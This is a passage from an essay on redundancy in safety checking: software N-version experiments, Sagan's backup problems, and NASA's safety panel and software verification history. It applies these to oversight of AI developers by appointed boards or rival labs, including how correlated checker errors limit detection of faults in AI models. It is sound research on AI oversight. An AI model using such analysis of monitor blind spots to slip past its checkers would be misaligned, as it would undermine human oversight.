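Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. One Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times, so chance alone would produce less than one shared failure on average. The Irvine program failed in all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed, a correlation of about 0.59.

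About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Even the student with the most professional experience in this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

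Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong. They also suggested that programmers may make many unrelated mistakes, but that compilers and testing catch those first and leave the shared ones. If so, checking by rivals would be less useful, because by the time a rival sees an AI model, its developer has probably fixed the faults that standard tests reveal, and the rival may use much the same tests.

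### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about 1990, quotes their objections at length, though it is not a neutral source. The critics said the experiment's student programmers had followed no proper development method, 200 test cases were far too few, and the program was too small to leave much room for diversity. They pointed to their own study, in which six teams used six programming languages under stricter rules. Of the 82 faults those teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

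Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed on an average of 0.07 percent of cases, lower than any failure rate the UCLA group had published. They also objected to counting identical faults, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms in detail, so its teams had less freedom to differ.

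A NASA-led follow-up is better evidence than either side's arguments. It used 20 programs from four universities and, according to Knight and Leveson, also found that failures were not independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the results. Its co-authors included Knight and John Kelly, one of the former students who had criticized him.

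In Knight and Leveson's data, a vote among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.07 percent to 0.004 percent, or roughly seventeenfold. Their 1986 failure counts imply that the cut would have been several hundredfold if the programs had failed independently. The extra programs were still worth having if failures were serious enough, but an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

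The same pattern appears when AI writes the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently, but having three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among another set of AI-written programs gained less than half of what it would have if their failures had been independent.

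### Finding an error and stopping it

A checker that could spot an error may still fail to stop it. The checker must have access to where the error is, notice it, and report it, and the program must then act on the report. The chance of stopping the error is the product of the chances of these four steps, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The numbers below are invented.

| | Appointed body | Rival developer |
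|---|---|---|
| Has access | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Sees the error | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reports it | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Program acts on the report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stops the error | about 0.20 | about 0.11 |

The appointed body stops only one error in five, although it has at least an even chance of succeeding at every step. The rival is much more skilled, but it has less access and reports less of what it finds.

More skill alone would not put this rival ahead of the appointed body, because it would stop only 14 percent of all errors even if it saw every one within its reach. It would overtake the appointed body if its access rose above about 0.72, which could happen if a law required companies to test each other's models before release. Publishing the rival's findings might make the program more likely to act, but the program would have to act on about 90 percent of the rival's reports for the rival to match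 the appointed body.

The ranking also reverses in the rival's favor if the program acts on fewer than about 28 percent of the appointed body's reports, which is quite possible if the body can only advise. The same happens if the body detects fewer than about 28 percent of the errors within its reach, and a board whose members had never trained a frontier model might do that badly.

Both checkers may depend on the same program to act on their reports, which would limit how much the second one adds. If they work independently, together they report about 54 percent of errors. But if the program would refuse to act on half of all errors no matter who reported them, the two checkers would stop only 27 percent, and no number of checkers could stop more than 50 percent.

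### Duplication in organizations

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, Martin Landau (1969) argued that officials are wrong to treat two agencies doing the same job as waste, as they often do. Engineers, by contrast, routinely fit backup parts. Landau begins with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft.

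Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) contrasts this idea with Robert McNamara's budgeting system at the Pentagon. McNamara's system was meant to expose duplicate projects, such as Navy and Air Force fighters, so that officials could replace them with a single best solution. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors.

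Merging the AI companies would be the kind of streamlining Landau opposed, but his argument is weaker if the companies already share most of their methods.

Checkers can also raise false alarms. C. F. Larry Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both missed problems and false alarms, and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle. NASA can make the mistake of launching an unsafe shuttle or of delaying a safe one. Requiring more people to approve a launch makes the first mistake less common and the second more common.

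Suppose two independent reviewers of NASA launches each approve 10 percent of unsafe launches and block 10 percent of safe ones. If both must approve, only 1 percent of unsafe launches go ahead, but NASA delays 19 percent of safe ones. If either can approve alone, 19 percent of unsafe launches go ahead, and NASA delays 1 percent of safe ones.

Hastings-Woodhouse's AGI board would add an extra approval step of this kind, and would cause some needless delays even if its members were competent. A rival developer has no vote, so its false alarms are easier to ignore. But a rival may raise more of them, because it gains when a competitor's release is late.

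### When a backup makes things worse

Scott Sagan (2004) asked in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* whether adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He identified three ways a backup can do harm.

First, a backup can cause an accident. An extra jet engine may keep an airliner flying when the others fail, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing calculated that its 777 would have a lower risk of serious accidents with two engines than with three or more. A nuclear site that adds guards has a similar problem if one of them is secretly working for the attackers.

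Second, people may do less because they expect someone else to catch what they miss. This can happen with guards but not with jet engines, because guards know they have backups. It can cancel the entire benefit of a second checker. Suppose one careful checker misses 10 percent of errors. After a second arrives, both relax and each misses 20 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12 percent of errors now get past both, more than the single checker missed.

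Third, a backup may encourage people to take larger risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints each had two rubber seals called O-rings. The night before the launch, managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, wanted to postpone it because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had weakened both. Other accounts put more blame on schedule pressure or NASA's procedures for judging acceptable risk. Still, an AI developer that trusted its safety board to catch mistakes might similarly be tempted to train a riskier model.

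Sagan's critics doubted that these effects were strong enough to matter. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) said that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to protecting nuclear sites. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect each other but showed how much Sagan's results depended on his assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, a larger force does much better than in Sagan's model and never becomes useless.

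Bunn also thought extra guards could make each one more effective. Guards who might run away from a fight they expect to lose may stay and fight as part of a larger force. A larger force can also require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a disaster. A later computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation can't show how strong the effects are at real sites.

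No public data existed on that when Bunn wrote. He proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already staged. People outside the guard force would design the exercises, since guards were unlikely to look hard for evidence of their own shirking. An AI developer could do something similar by planting known faults in a model and recording which ones each checker missed. It could then estimate p and r, at least for the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.

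## Whether NASA heeded the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has published reports since 1971, and in that time NASA has lost two space shuttles and 14 astronauts. A reader can compare the Panel's warnings with what went wrong and with what NASA did about them, although nobody has tested the Panel by planting faults in spacecraft to see which ones it would miss. The Panel can't stop a launch or order a repair, so NASA acts on its advice only if the advice is convincing or awkward to ignore.

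### From the Apollo fire to Challenger

In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo capsule during a launch rehearsal. NASA essentially investigated the fire itself because politicians trusted it to, according to *Déjà vu all over again*, a Space Review essay on NASA's attitude to risk. On August 21, Congress passed the law that created the Panel, according to NASA's online index *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Annual Reports*. Under the law, the Panel reviews the safety studies and plans that NASA refers to it, advises the Administrator on hazards and safety standards, and does other work the Administrator requests.

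This works well enough for a hazard that NASA already takes seriously. It works less well for one that managers have grown used to, since they have little reason to refer it to anybody. Managers had grown used to the faulty booster joint that destroyed Challenger in January 1986. Engineers had seen the problem on earlier launches, but the agency had come to handle it in its routine reviews. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, concluded that the Panel's efforts had not been specific or immediate enough to prevent it.

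### The 1996 review of staff cuts

Ten years later NASA was shrinking its workforce and handing most of the work of preparing shuttles for flight to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The White House wanted to know whether this was safe, so the Administrator asked the Panel to review it. Cowing (1996), in *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Review of Shuttle Program Risks*, reprints the summary of the Panel's review, which contains 22 recommendations.

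The Panel saw "minimal adverse safety implications, especially in the short term", largely because the people then in place were dedicated to making the new arrangement work. But it warned NASA not to be misled by early success, since the real test would come after many of them had left and their successors had taken over.

The Panel's most perceptive warning was that NASA would lose an informal source of information about problems if it withdrew its staff from the work floor. Contractor employees who were reluctant to take a problem to their own bosses could mention it to the NASA staff working beside them, and the Panel did not think that audits and statistics could replace this. It asked NASA to keep people on the floor. It also worried that the contract's rewards and penalties might lead the contractor to act in ways neither side had foreseen.

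Another recommendation was that the contractor report each unexpected event to NASA and say whether it was "in-family", meaning similar to what engineers had seen before. NASA would have the final say over that label. The rule was sensible, but it probably would not have saved Columbia, the second shuttle NASA lost. Foam had struck the shuttle during every launch, so another foam strike would likely have counted as in-family.

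The review's effect on NASA is hard to judge. The Panel wanted NASA to put off any decision to fly eight or nine times a year until it had more experience with the new contract. By September 2001 NASA had flown eight missions in 11 months, but by then it had had five years to gain that experience. In early 2002 the Panel reported no safety shortfall that it could trace to the workforce. NASA may have managed the cuts carefully because of the Panel, or it may have intended to anyway.

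The Panel's recommendation on funding clearly failed. It had asked Congress and NASA to provide enough money to make the new contract safe, but by 2002 it thought the shuttle's budget was too small even to keep risk from rising.

### Deferred upgrades

In its report for 2000, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel urged NASA, the White House and Congress to plan for the shuttle to fly for many more years. NASA agreed in writing. The Panel's *Annual Report for 2001* (2002) found that planning had become even more short-term. NASA was using money meant for long-term safety work to pay for current flights.

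In this case, NASA replied to the Panel but clearly did not heed it. The agency did not dispute the warning, and it then moved further in the direction the Panel had warned against.

Senators heard much the same at a hearing on September 6, 2001, according to *Shuttle Safety* (2004), the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record. Bill Nelson of Florida said NASA planned to cancel or delay all but one of the shuttle's pending safety upgrades. It had stopped work on an electric power unit it had earlier ranked among its highest safety priorities. At Kennedy Space Center, concrete was falling from the ceiling of the building where NASA assembled the shuttles.

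Richard Blomberg, who chaired the Panel, testified that day. The subcommittee's chairman, Ron Wyden, quoted Blomberg's earlier remark that nobody at NASA would cross the safety line on purpose, but "you can get fairly close to the line without knowing it".

The following March, the Panel wrote that its safety concerns had "never been greater". In April, Blomberg told Congress he had "never been as worried for space shuttle safety" as he was then, according to Government Executive's *NASA denies allegations surrounding dismissal of safety advisers*.

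NASA was not wholly free to follow this advice. The shuttle program faced a shortfall of more than $200 million, and the space station had overrun its budget by more than $4 billion. The Panel could advise the Administrator to keep the upgrades, but it had no power over the program or over the White House and Congress, which set NASA's budget.

### What Blomberg feared and what happened

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a suitcase-sized piece of foam had fallen from the fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Blomberg had been very alarmed less than a year before, but that does not necessarily mean NASA ignored a warning of the accident.

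In its report for 2001, the Panel wrote that safety had "not yet been compromised" and that NASA always met its requirements for acceptable risk. But the Panel expected trouble later, as parts wore out and experienced staff retired. It gave four examples of delayed upgrades that would reduce risk: better monitoring of the main engines, new cockpit electronics, the separation of backup wiring, and a valve to isolate the radiators. None of these would have prevented the foam from breaking Columbia's wing.

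The Panel wrote that well-meaning managers might not know when they had crossed from safe to unsafe operation. This general description fits the foam strikes well, but an engineer reading it in 2002 would not have known to look at the fuel tank.

Foam was already hitting the shuttle while the Panel was vouching for current safety, so on this point the Panel made the same mistake as NASA (a correlated error). Much of what the Panel knew came from NASA and its contractors, whom it thanked for their "full cooperation". If NASA's engineers and managers regarded foam as a maintenance problem, their briefings would have given the Panel little reason to think otherwise.

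### The removals of 2001

Two days after the accident, The New York Times reported that NASA had fired five of the Panel's members and two of its consultants. Government Executive's summary of the story said NASA did this "last year", after an expert warned that the shuttle would have safety problems without more money. The summary suggests that NASA fired Blomberg's colleagues because of his testimony, but the Panel's own report gives a different order of events.

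| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2001 | The Panel's report for 2000 calls for longer-term planning of shuttle safety |
| April 2001 | NASA adopts a new charter that requires members to rotate |
| Soon afterwards | NASA asks five of the nine members and two consultants to step down, and a sixth member leaves at about the same time |
| September 6, 2001 | Blomberg, still the chair, appears before the Senate subcommittee |
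| March 2002 | The Panel publishes its report for 2001 |
| April 2002 | Blomberg tells Congress that he has never been so worried |
| February 1, 2003 | Columbia breaks up |

The removals therefore came after the Panel's milder warnings about long-term planning, but about a year before its most famous one.

NASA said it wanted fresh talent, and William Readdy, its head of space flight, denied that anyone had been fired. The members had served an average of 12 years, and the new charter limited them to six. A later charter, from November 2003, traces the six-year limit to the Panel's founding statute, so the agency was arguably enforcing an old rule. Former members rejected NASA's explanation and accused the agency of "developing institutional myopia" about their warnings. The Times reported that the sixth member had resigned in anger.

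Some of the evidence favors NASA. The Panel filled the seats using a succession plan it already had, and five of the six new members had been Panel consultants. Blomberg stayed on as chair for about another year, although Government Executive lists him among those forced out by the April 2001 rule. The renewed Panel was also more alarmed than the old one, so any attempt by NASA to silence its critics failed.

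It is harder for NASA to explain why so many members had to leave at once. A rule about terms could have taken effect over several years, but two-thirds of the members changed within months. This delayed the Panel's work, and the new members were only settling in by December. Several of them had helped to run the shuttle program. Robert Sieck had directed shuttle processing at Kennedy, and Sidney Gutierrez had commanded a shuttle. They would have understood the vehicle well, but they may also have shared NASA's assumptions about it. The eight new consultants included Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with John Knight had shown how often programmers working separately make the same mistakes.

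The Administrator could replace most of the Panel by rewriting its charter, which made retaliation easy, but I don't think these facts establish that any occurred.

### The resignations of 2003

After the accident, the Panel became more specific and its relationship with NASA worsened. At a meeting on March 25, 2003, members and astronauts complained that the agency cared too little about giving shuttle crews a means of escape. Cowing (2004), in *NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, recalls that people nearly lost their tempers. People inside NASA had long grumbled that the Panel behaved as if it were managing the agency.

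Shirley McCarty, who had succeeded Blomberg as chair, later told The New York Times that NASA was not receptive to two of the Panel's requests. One was for an escape system, and the other was that the safety officer for a flight no longer report to the officials in charge of flying it.

CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit* reports that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its findings that August, judged that the Panel lacked influence. Members of the Senate Appropriations Committee instead criticized the Panel for failing to spot signs of danger. The Board's criticism implies that NASA should have listened to the Panel more, but listening would not have helped if the Panel had missed the danger. The senators seem to have been right about the foam.

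Flight International reported that all nine members and both consultants resigned in September. According to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003), McCarty wrote to the Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, that the resignations would leave him and Congress free to "revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission". She told the Times more bluntly, "One wants to get out of the way when you're in the way."

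NASA did soon start to separate technical authority from the people running flights. The investigation board had recommended an independent authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to them, and NASA began setting up a new engineering and safety center in response. This resembled what McCarty's group had wanted for safety officers. The Panel deserves some credit for reaching a similar idea, but not for the change itself, which NASA made after a public investigation of seven deaths.

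### A new charter

O'Keefe signed a new charter for the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel on November 18, 2003, and appointed new members. The Panel's *First Quarterly Report for 2004* (2004) reprints the charter. The Panel would report every quarter instead of once a year, and immediately if a finding was urgent. Its members would choose their own chair.

The charter did not change the Panel's standing on most of the five points of independence. The Administrator appointed the members for two years at a time and decided whether to reappoint them. NASA's safety office provided the budget, $555,000 a year, and the support staff, who were full-time NASA employees. The Panel reported to the Administrator, and to the rest of NASA only through the Administrator. No one at NASA was required to respond to the Panel. The charter would lapse after two years unless the Administrator renewed it.

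O'Keefe did bring in people who knew what had gone wrong. Steve Wallace had sat on the Columbia board, and Deborah Grubbe had consulted for it. Two others were serving on the group that checked whether the shuttle was ready to fly again.

A 2005 law made the Panel an adviser to Congress as well as to the Administrator, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2007* (2008). The law also extended the Panel's work to NASA's management and safety culture, and required it to check whether NASA was following the Columbia board's recommendations. The Panel still could not make NASA do anything, but an Administrator who ignored its advice now had to expect that the lawmakers who set NASA's budget would read about it.

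### Early complaints of silence

The rebuilt Panel soon faced the opposite complaint to the one made about its predecessor. In January 2004 NASA canceled a shuttle mission to repair the Hubble Space Telescope. O'Keefe said the mission was unsafe because astronauts visiting Hubble could not shelter in the space station if their shuttle was damaged. Critics suspected that the real reason was the President's new space policy.

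The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel seemed well placed to judge the decision, but as of its April meeting the Panel had not discussed it and did not plan to. Its chair, Joseph Dyer, a retired admiral, told Cowing that the Panel would not be "well served" by doing so. Wallace thought the issue was a matter for experts. Members compared themselves to a board of directors that meets quarterly and comments on progress. Cowing concluded that an advisory board afraid to give advice was a waste of everyone's time.

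Dyer did say the Panel was impatient with NASA's slow progress on the independent technical authority. A group that meets four times a year can't examine every decision, but the Hubble decision was an odd one to skip. An agency can neglect safety or use it as an excuse, and nobody else had the job of telling outsiders which NASA was doing.

### The published log

In its report for 2000, the Panel began its most useful practice, which was to publish NASA's reply to each recommendation with a short comment and a label of open, closed or continuing. These entries take up about 30 pages of the report for 2001 and about 60 of the report for 2007. They make up a little for the fact that NASA has no duty to reply, because anyone can see which recommendations are still open and for how long.

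A closed item means the Panel was satisfied, not necessarily that NASA changed course. The log also leaves out some of the Panel's successes. The findings in the 2001 report generally covered only problems still open at the end of the year, and the Panel had settled many others with NASA before then. So a reader who judges the Panel by its published findings sees mostly the advice that NASA was slow to take.

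In 2007 much of the Panel's work was checking whether NASA had followed other people's advice. The Columbia board had made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA was supposed to carry out before flying again. A separate task group had found that NASA fell short on three of those 15. The three dealt with foam coming off the tank, strengthening the shuttle against debris, and inspecting and repairing its heat shield in orbit. By 2007 NASA had modified the tank, fitted thicker side windows, and developed cameras and repair methods. The Columbia board caused these changes, and the Panel's role was to make sure that NASA did not forget the unfinished ones.

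The Panel's own new concern was Orion, the capsule NASA was designing to replace the shuttle. When Orion turned out too heavy, engineers stripped it down to the minimum and made each safety feature "earn its way in" by justifying its weight and cost. The Panel feared that this would favor features with persuasive advocates and leave out protection against hazards that nobody discovered until the capsule was flying. Constellation, the program that Orion belonged to, was cancelled under the next President, so it is hard to tell what the warning would have achieved.

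In the same report the Panel, which had no right of access, had to ask NASA to give it more specific information, send its best-informed people to meetings, and keep it up to date on relevant developments.

The Panel's best-documented success is still from 2012, when NASA credited it for a new rule on independent software checks. That recommendation was narrow and cheap, and NASA could carry it out without asking Congress for money. The warnings about the shuttle's budget were broader, and acting on them would have been expensive and required money from Congress.

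### Starliner

In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed test, but had so much trouble that NASA brought it back without them. In December 2025 the Panel recommended that NASA reconsider how it handles such incidents, according to isstracker.pl's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*. In its annual report two months later, the Panel asked NASA to require a "timely declaration" whenever there is a mishap or a serious close call, according to NASA's summary.

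The label matters because it determines how an agency investigates an incident and who hears about it. NASA did not put the flight in its most serious category, Type A, until a report it released in February 2026 (Spaceflight Now, *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, 2026).

This change came after the Panel raised the subject in public and before the Panel published its annual report. The Panel may have hastened the change, but NASA was probably already working on the question, because it could hardly have written a full report on the flight in the two months after the December meeting. The recommendation concerns the next incident, so how quickly NASA declares that incident will show whether it has heeded the Panel.

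### Artemis III

Artemis III offers the best evidence that the Panel changed a major program. The mission was supposed to make the first landing in Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon. In its report for 2023, the Panel pointed out how many things the crew would be doing for the first time. By 2025 it had concluded that NASA could not carry out the mission as planned with proper safety margins. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* lists some of the "stacking of firsts" that concerned the Panel, including a new lander, new spacesuits, complicated docking in orbit and a landing near the lunar south pole. The Panel also doubted that SpaceX could prepare the lander and test its refueling in time. It formally recommended that NASA reconsider the mission's goals and design, perhaps by spreading the new steps over several flights.

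The Panel published this advice on February 25, 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. Two days later, the new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, roughly followed it. Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit to practice meeting the landers, and a later mission would make the landing.

Two days was too little time for NASA to redesign a Moon mission in response to the report. Isaacman said NASA was "already on the path to implementing change" and that the report added urgency. But the Panel had first raised the problem two years earlier and had announced its recommendation in December, so he had plenty of time to consider it.

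NASA also had a practical reason to postpone the landing. The Space Review observed that neither lander would be ready to carry a crew to the surface in time for a 2027 launch of Artemis III, so the landing would have slipped whatever the Panel thought. NASA could have delayed the flight until a lander was ready, but it kept the flight and made it a test like Apollo 9, which tried out the lunar module in Earth orbit before anyone landed in one. I suspect that the missing landers forced NASA to postpone the landing, and that the Panel's argument helped determine what NASA did with the flight. Others had made the same argument, so the Panel can't take full credit even for the change to the flight.

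NASA did not change the mission during the two years when it had only the Panel's warning to act on, but did so once it had a new Administrator and a schedule it could not meet.

### Artemis IV and the refueling dispute

Postponing the landing moved many of the first-time steps to Artemis IV, which NASA plans for 2028. On October 22, 2026, the Panel praised Isaacman's changes and said it would soon recommend that he re-examine Artemis IV too. The wording was almost the same as its recommendation on Artemis III.

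*NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports how Charlie Precourt, a Panel member and former astronaut, explained the concerns. SpaceX and Blue Origin are building landers that must refuel in space. Their extremely cold propellants gradually boil away, so the landers need a fuel depot in orbit, which nobody has built. SpaceX hopes to demonstrate transferring such propellant in early 2027 and to land without a crew late that year. NASA requires only one uncrewed landing, after which the lander must restart its engine but does not have to take off and return to lunar orbit. The first crew to land might therefore depend on a maneuver that their type of lander had never performed. They would also have fewer ways to abort than the Apollo crews did.

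Precourt said the Panel had heard that SpaceX would need about 22 launches to fuel one lander. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied on X that this was "way too high" and that the number would be "more like 6 to 8". *NASA Safety Panel Says a Starship Moon Landing Needs 22 Launches* (Phelan, 2026) reports that former NASA Administrator Michael Griffin had told Congress a year earlier that estimates ranged from 10 to 20.

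The difference matters because each launch could fail. With a hypothetical 98 percent chance of success per tanker flight, SpaceX would have about an 85 percent chance of completing eight flights without a failure, but only about 64 percent for 22. Losing a tanker would not hurt the astronauts, who would not have left yet, but it would cause a delay during which more of the stored fuel would boil away. Even without failures, 22 flights at one a week would take about five months.

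Neither side has published its calculations. Precourt was passing on an estimate that someone had given the Panel, and he introduced it with "I think". Musk knows far more about his own rocket but has a contract to protect. Dinner (2026) reports in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* that the number was still unknown in early November, and that the plan involves refueling in two separate orbits. An adviser with its own engineers could have calculated a range and published it with the assumptions. The Panel has up to nine part-time experts and a small staff, so it can tell the public that a problem exists but can't do much to settle a dispute like this.

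When NASA gave an update on the Artemis program the day after the meeting, it had not changed its plan for Artemis IV. It still aimed to land in 2028 and would choose between the two landers once testing showed which was better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). The Panel had not yet formally issued its recommendation, so it is too early to call this a refusal.

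### Too cautious, or too fond of NASA's own designs

Isaacman stated the case against cautious advisers well in his speech at that update, Isaacman (2026), *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*. He said NASA would not let "endless deliberation" hold up engineering or believe that "more time, more money, and flying less" make its work safer. He expects China to be able to land astronauts within three years. His case includes a real safety argument as well as a political one, because engineers learn from flying and teams that rarely launch get out of practice.

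The Panel partly agrees, since it wants NASA to keep up "a consistent cadence of flight missions". Its history also doesn't fit the charge of excessive caution very well. In 1996 it accepted the move to a single contractor, and in 2002 it wrote that the shuttle was still safe to fly. Before the Columbia accident, it was too reassuring about current flights, though it was pessimistic about later ones.

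It is easier to argue that the Panel prefers NASA to keep work in-house. In 2002 it thought the shuttle could keep serving the space station with enough investment, and it was wary of plans to privatize the shuttle. In its report for 2007, it praised NASA for taking charge of integrating Constellation's parts instead of leaving that to a contractor. In its latest annual report, the Panel wants NASA to rethink how it buys human spaceflight from companies. Some of the Panel's leading members, including Precourt and the current chair, Susan Helms, are former NASA astronauts, and they may be more comfortable with the way NASA used to build things.

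But the Panel has also criticized NASA's own designs. It objected to how engineers were cutting weight from Orion, a NASA project, and listed extending the shuttle's life among the risky ways to keep reaching the space station. Its doubts about Artemis IV apply to both companies' landers and to NASA's test requirements. Safety may also justify a preference for in-house control, as it did in 1996, when the Panel wanted NASA staff on the work floor so that contractor employees could confide in them.

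If SpaceX transfers propellant in orbit in 2027 as planned, engineers will be able to measure how much each flight delivers and how much boils away. They will then have a much better idea whether Musk's refueling figure or Precourt's was closer.

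## What NASA's software verification facility finds and misses

A 2012 rule, which NASA credits to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, requires an independent software check for some missions. The Fairmont facility does these checks. Its engineers read the requirements and code themselves, whereas the Panel's part-time members learn much of what they know from NASA's briefings. The engineers also log the errors they find, which provides at least some numbers for judging their work.

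### Errors in the code and errors in the requirements

In 1999 NASA lost one Mars probe because software did not match its written requirements, the kind of error verification should catch. It lost another that year, probably because the requirements were incomplete, which is a problem for validation.

The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators used ground software that reported the thrusters' push in pound-seconds, although its specification called for newton-seconds. They underestimated the push by a factor of about 4.45, and the orbiter flew too deep into the atmosphere. Anyone who compared the software's output with the specification could have found the mistake. NASA's investigators wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had independently verified and validated the ground software.

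NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Its software probably mistook the jolt of the legs unfolding for a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 meters up. The software's requirements did not describe that jolt, so checking the software against them would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, a checker would have needed to know how the legs behaved.

### How a check proceeds

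NASA has used rankings to choose among missions that do not automatically qualify for checking. In a 2006 profile of the facility, SpaceNews reported that headquarters ranked missions by importance and risk, and the facility then planned its year based on its own judgment and budget.

The engineers start with the requirements, because mistakes cost less to fix early. Later they compare the design and code with those requirements and run their own analyses and tests. According to a NASA practice sheet, the aim is to ensure that software follows its specification, works under real mission conditions and performs no unintended functions.

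The space shuttle is the best-documented example. A checker who found an error in its software wrote a discrepancy report. A severity 1 error could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew, a severity 2 error could spoil the mission, and a severity 3 error had a workaround. Severities 4 and 5 covered very minor mistakes. The severity rating did not depend on how likely the error was to cause trouble.

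A software control board, which included the checkers, made the final decisions on changes. The program, not the checkers, decided whether to waive an error, which meant accepting the risk and flying anyway. One shuttle mission in 1992 flew with 50 waivers on its primary software. The checkers found seven severity 1 errors in the software for aborted flights, and the program waived six of them. Those errors could cause harm only after an unusual chain of failures, so the waivers may have been reasonable.

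### The plan to drop the shuttle's checkers

IBM wrote the shuttle's primary flight software, and in the 1980s it also did most of the checking that NASA called independent. After the Challenger accident, NASA gave that job to another company, Intermetrics. By 1992 the shuttle program office wanted to end the arrangement, which cost $3.2 million a year, about 3 percent of what NASA spent on the shuttle's flight software. The office admitted that the checkers had been valuable, but thought the developers' process had matured enough to make them unnecessary.

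The office had a reasonable case. By IBM's own measure, its internal checks caught 98 percent of errors before the first release of each version. Only eight severity 1 errors had remained in primary software that flew, and none had shown up in flight.

NASA asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science and engineering, whether to go ahead with the cut. Nancy Leveson, who had helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, chaired the committee. The committee's interim report, reprinted in the council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), opposed the cut.

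The committee's best evidence was the checkers' log. In about four years, Intermetrics and its subcontractor had written or prompted 37 discrepancy reports. Twelve concerned severity 1 errors, several of which the developers' own process had missed. Four of the 12 involved the way the primary software worked with the backup software, which Rockwell wrote, and one of those four could have shut down all the main engines.

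IBM and Rockwell had each tested their own programs carefully, but neither had much reason to study the boundary between its programs and the other's. Such boundaries are still a weak point. On its first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, Boeing's Starliner capsule read the time from its rocket too early, which set its clock wrong by 11 hours. It then burned so much fuel that it could not reach the space station.

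The committee gave other reasons that apply to any long-running program. The developers worked by consensus, which can discourage a lone doubter. Experienced programmers were leaving for newer projects, and IBM estimated that a replacement needed two years to understand the software. NASA also kept changing the software, and each of the two latest updates had altered about 5 percent of the code. The committee warned that such changes tend to introduce new errors.

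A safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center offered to take over some of the work, but it planned to check only whether the developers had followed their procedures, without evaluating the software itself. The committee did not think this would provide the same benefits.

IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the committee's report, which had called the shuttle's development process "not adequate" without independent checks. Each organization said the evidence did not support this for its own part of the work. The committee replied that it had meant the process as a whole. NASA made the independent checkers a permanent part of the program, according to the National Research Council.

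### Whether the shuttle checks were worth the money

The committee thought nobody could accurately assess the risk of a software accident, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how high the risk had to be to justify the cost of the checks. Intermetrics had 40 people checking the software at first and 24 by 1992, so NASA probably spent $1 million to $2 million for each severity 1 error they found. Endeavour, the shuttle that replaced Challenger, cost about $2 billion. The checks were worth their cost if an average severity 1 error had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a shuttle, even without counting the lives of the crew.

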